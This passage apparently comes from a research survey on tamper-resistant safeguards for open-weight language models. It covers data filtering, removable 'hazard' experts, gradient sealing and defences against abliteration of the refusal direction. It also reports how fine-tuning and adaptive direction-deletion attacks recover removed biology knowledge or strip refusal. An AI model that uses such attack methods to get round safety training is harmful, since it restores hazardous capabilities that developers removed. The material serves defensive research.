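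Filtering looks much weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. They removed the most heavily medical documents, a fifth of all tokens, from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed to train on only 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, well before it learns the facts that an exam tests.

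Glarou and Jaggi then combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the finished filtered model instead raised the number by only about half. The advantage of adding suppression grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion.

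Suppression barely affected how well the largest model predicted general text, but it did some damage to the model's performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine. Loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone. The gain in resistance is also small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens equal about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and no method in the study withstood the whole attack.

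Filtering may also fail when related data supplies enough information for a model to reconstruct the missing knowledge. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may still be able to recover harmful capabilities by fine-tuning and probing biological models trained on filtered data.

### Putting a capability where it can be cut out

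Another approach is to gather a capability in one part of the model and delete that part. In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Gradient routing lets chosen texts change only a designated part of the network, so that what the model learns from them collects in that part. Doing this during pretraining requires training a new model, so it can't help with existing models.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many parallel networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers added eight experts to every layer. During training, they let hazardous text update only the new experts and ordinary text update only the original ones, and they trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. They then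 removed the new experts and used RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained.

The knowledge moved only partly into the new experts. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing only those experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%. Applying only RMU to the original model lowered it to 41.6%, and doing both lowered it to 32.4%. Putting the experts back into the cleaned model raised accuracy to 80.8%, so a developer could keep the full version for approved users and release the version without the experts.

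The benefit of removing experts is clearer after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions on 250 million tokens of general instructions that contained no life-science material. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, in per cent.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| Experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4 | 63.0 |
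| Same, with the experts put back during fine-tuning | 32.4 | 42.8 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% result, but only the developer can get it, because it requires putting the hazardous experts back during fine-tuning and cutting them out again afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the 63.0% result is more relevant to tampering. At 63.0%, the model has regained about 65% of its original margin over guessing, compared with 92% for RMU alone. The fine-tuning data were also harmless, whereas an attacker would probably use hazardous text.

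The removal moderately reduces general performance. Before fine-tuning, it lowered Qwen's score on general exam questions from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the drop on these questions, so the removal erases some legitimate knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

### Blocking what training can change

Li and colleagues used a method called gradient sealing to try to make a capability hard to learn. Feed-forward layers in Llama and Qwen models contain gates that each pass a number u through a function called SiLU. During training, the signal that reaches the weights behind a gate is multiplied by the slope of SiLU at u. That slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10. Pushing u far below zero therefore almost stops training from changing those weights.

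To choose the gates, the researchers briefly trained a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and noted which gates rose most. They then trained the original model to keep these gates low on forbidden text, suppress forbidden answers and preserve its other abilities. The seal was far from complete. In one Qwen model, the average size of the slopes fell by about 24% on forbidden text and by 11% on text the model should still handle normally.

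In the tests on hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues' attack was probably too weak to separate good defences from poor ones. After the attack on Zephyr-7B, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP's biology questions, a model treated with RMU scored 34.8%, and the undefended model scored 65.4%. Yet McKinney and colleagues had needed no more than 200 training steps to restore nearly all the accuracy that RMU removed from Zephyr-7B.

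Another test examined whether sealing could stop models from learning facts about invented authors. The attacker's and defender's data covered the same subject but did not overlap. The measure was the highest score an attack reached without ruining the model. For Llama-3.2-1B, sealing reduced this score from 50.1 to 27.9, compared with 30.5 for the best alternative. For Qwen3.5-9B, the score was 98.4 with sealing and 98.5 without any defence.

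The defences appear to do only modest harm to a model's usefulness. Li and colleagues adjusted every defence so that the model kept at least 95% of its usefulness before the attack, and three sealed models could still learn economics. But an attack may reopen a closed gate by changing other weights that feed into it. Rosati and colleagues describe the same limit on guarantees, since how a model responds to training at release doesn't determine how it will respond later in an attack.

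### Making refusal harder to delete

Defending refusal leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, but refusal might survive deletion better if it didn't depend on one direction.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to spread refusal over more directions by training three chat models to refuse at greater length. Each training response gave a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then an ethical reason for it. In the original models, deleting the most damaging refusal direction lowered the refusal rate to between 14% and 21%. In the retrained models, the rate stayed between 91% and 97% after the same procedure.

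The extra training lowered exam scores by about 1 point. Deleting the direction then damaged the trained models more than the originals. In Llama-2 7B, for example, deleting it lowered exam scores by 4.6 points in the trained model and 0.7 points in the original. This fits the idea that refusal had become more mixed up with other abilities.

Another possible explanation is that the training may have moved the refusal to a later point in the answer instead of spreading it over more directions. Difference in means usually compares activations at the end of the prompt, when these models are about to write a neutral overview, not a refusal. The refusal score also came from a judge that classified answers as safe or unsafe, so an answer containing only the overview might have counted as a refusal.

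Other defences are designed to mislead the attacker. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, changed a few neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a strong signal perpendicular to refusal. An attacker who compares harmful and harmless prompts then mostly finds the decoy. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 85% to 1.8%, but an attacker who adapted to the decoy succeeded 65% of the time. Each run of the method takes about two minutes on one GPU. Of the defences they tested that need more compute, the best did only slightly better, at 58%.

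In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaced the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes and adjusted later layers to recognise them. After an attack, the refusal score was 2.2 points higher than without the defence in Llama-3-8B and 14.7 points higher in Gemma-2-9B. The defence also damaged Gemma's usefulness more than Llama's.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that many earlier defences protect against one estimate of the refusal direction, but an attacker can make another from different prompts or layers. They instead train a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction an attacker would find. They measure the separation as the squared difference between the two averages, divided by the sum of the two variances. If the averages differ by 4 and each variance is 1, the separation is 16/2 = 8, and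 reducing the difference to 1 lowers it to 0.5. The training also rewards the model for still refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Across eight models, this method had the best average on a score combining low harm with answer quality.

Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning, an important class of attacks, and Muhamed and colleagues excluded it. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning adapted to the defence defeats tamper-resistant safeguards in general, even when the attacker has to preserve the model's other abilities. A model could therefore keep refusing after every deletion an attacker tries but stop refusing after a little more training.
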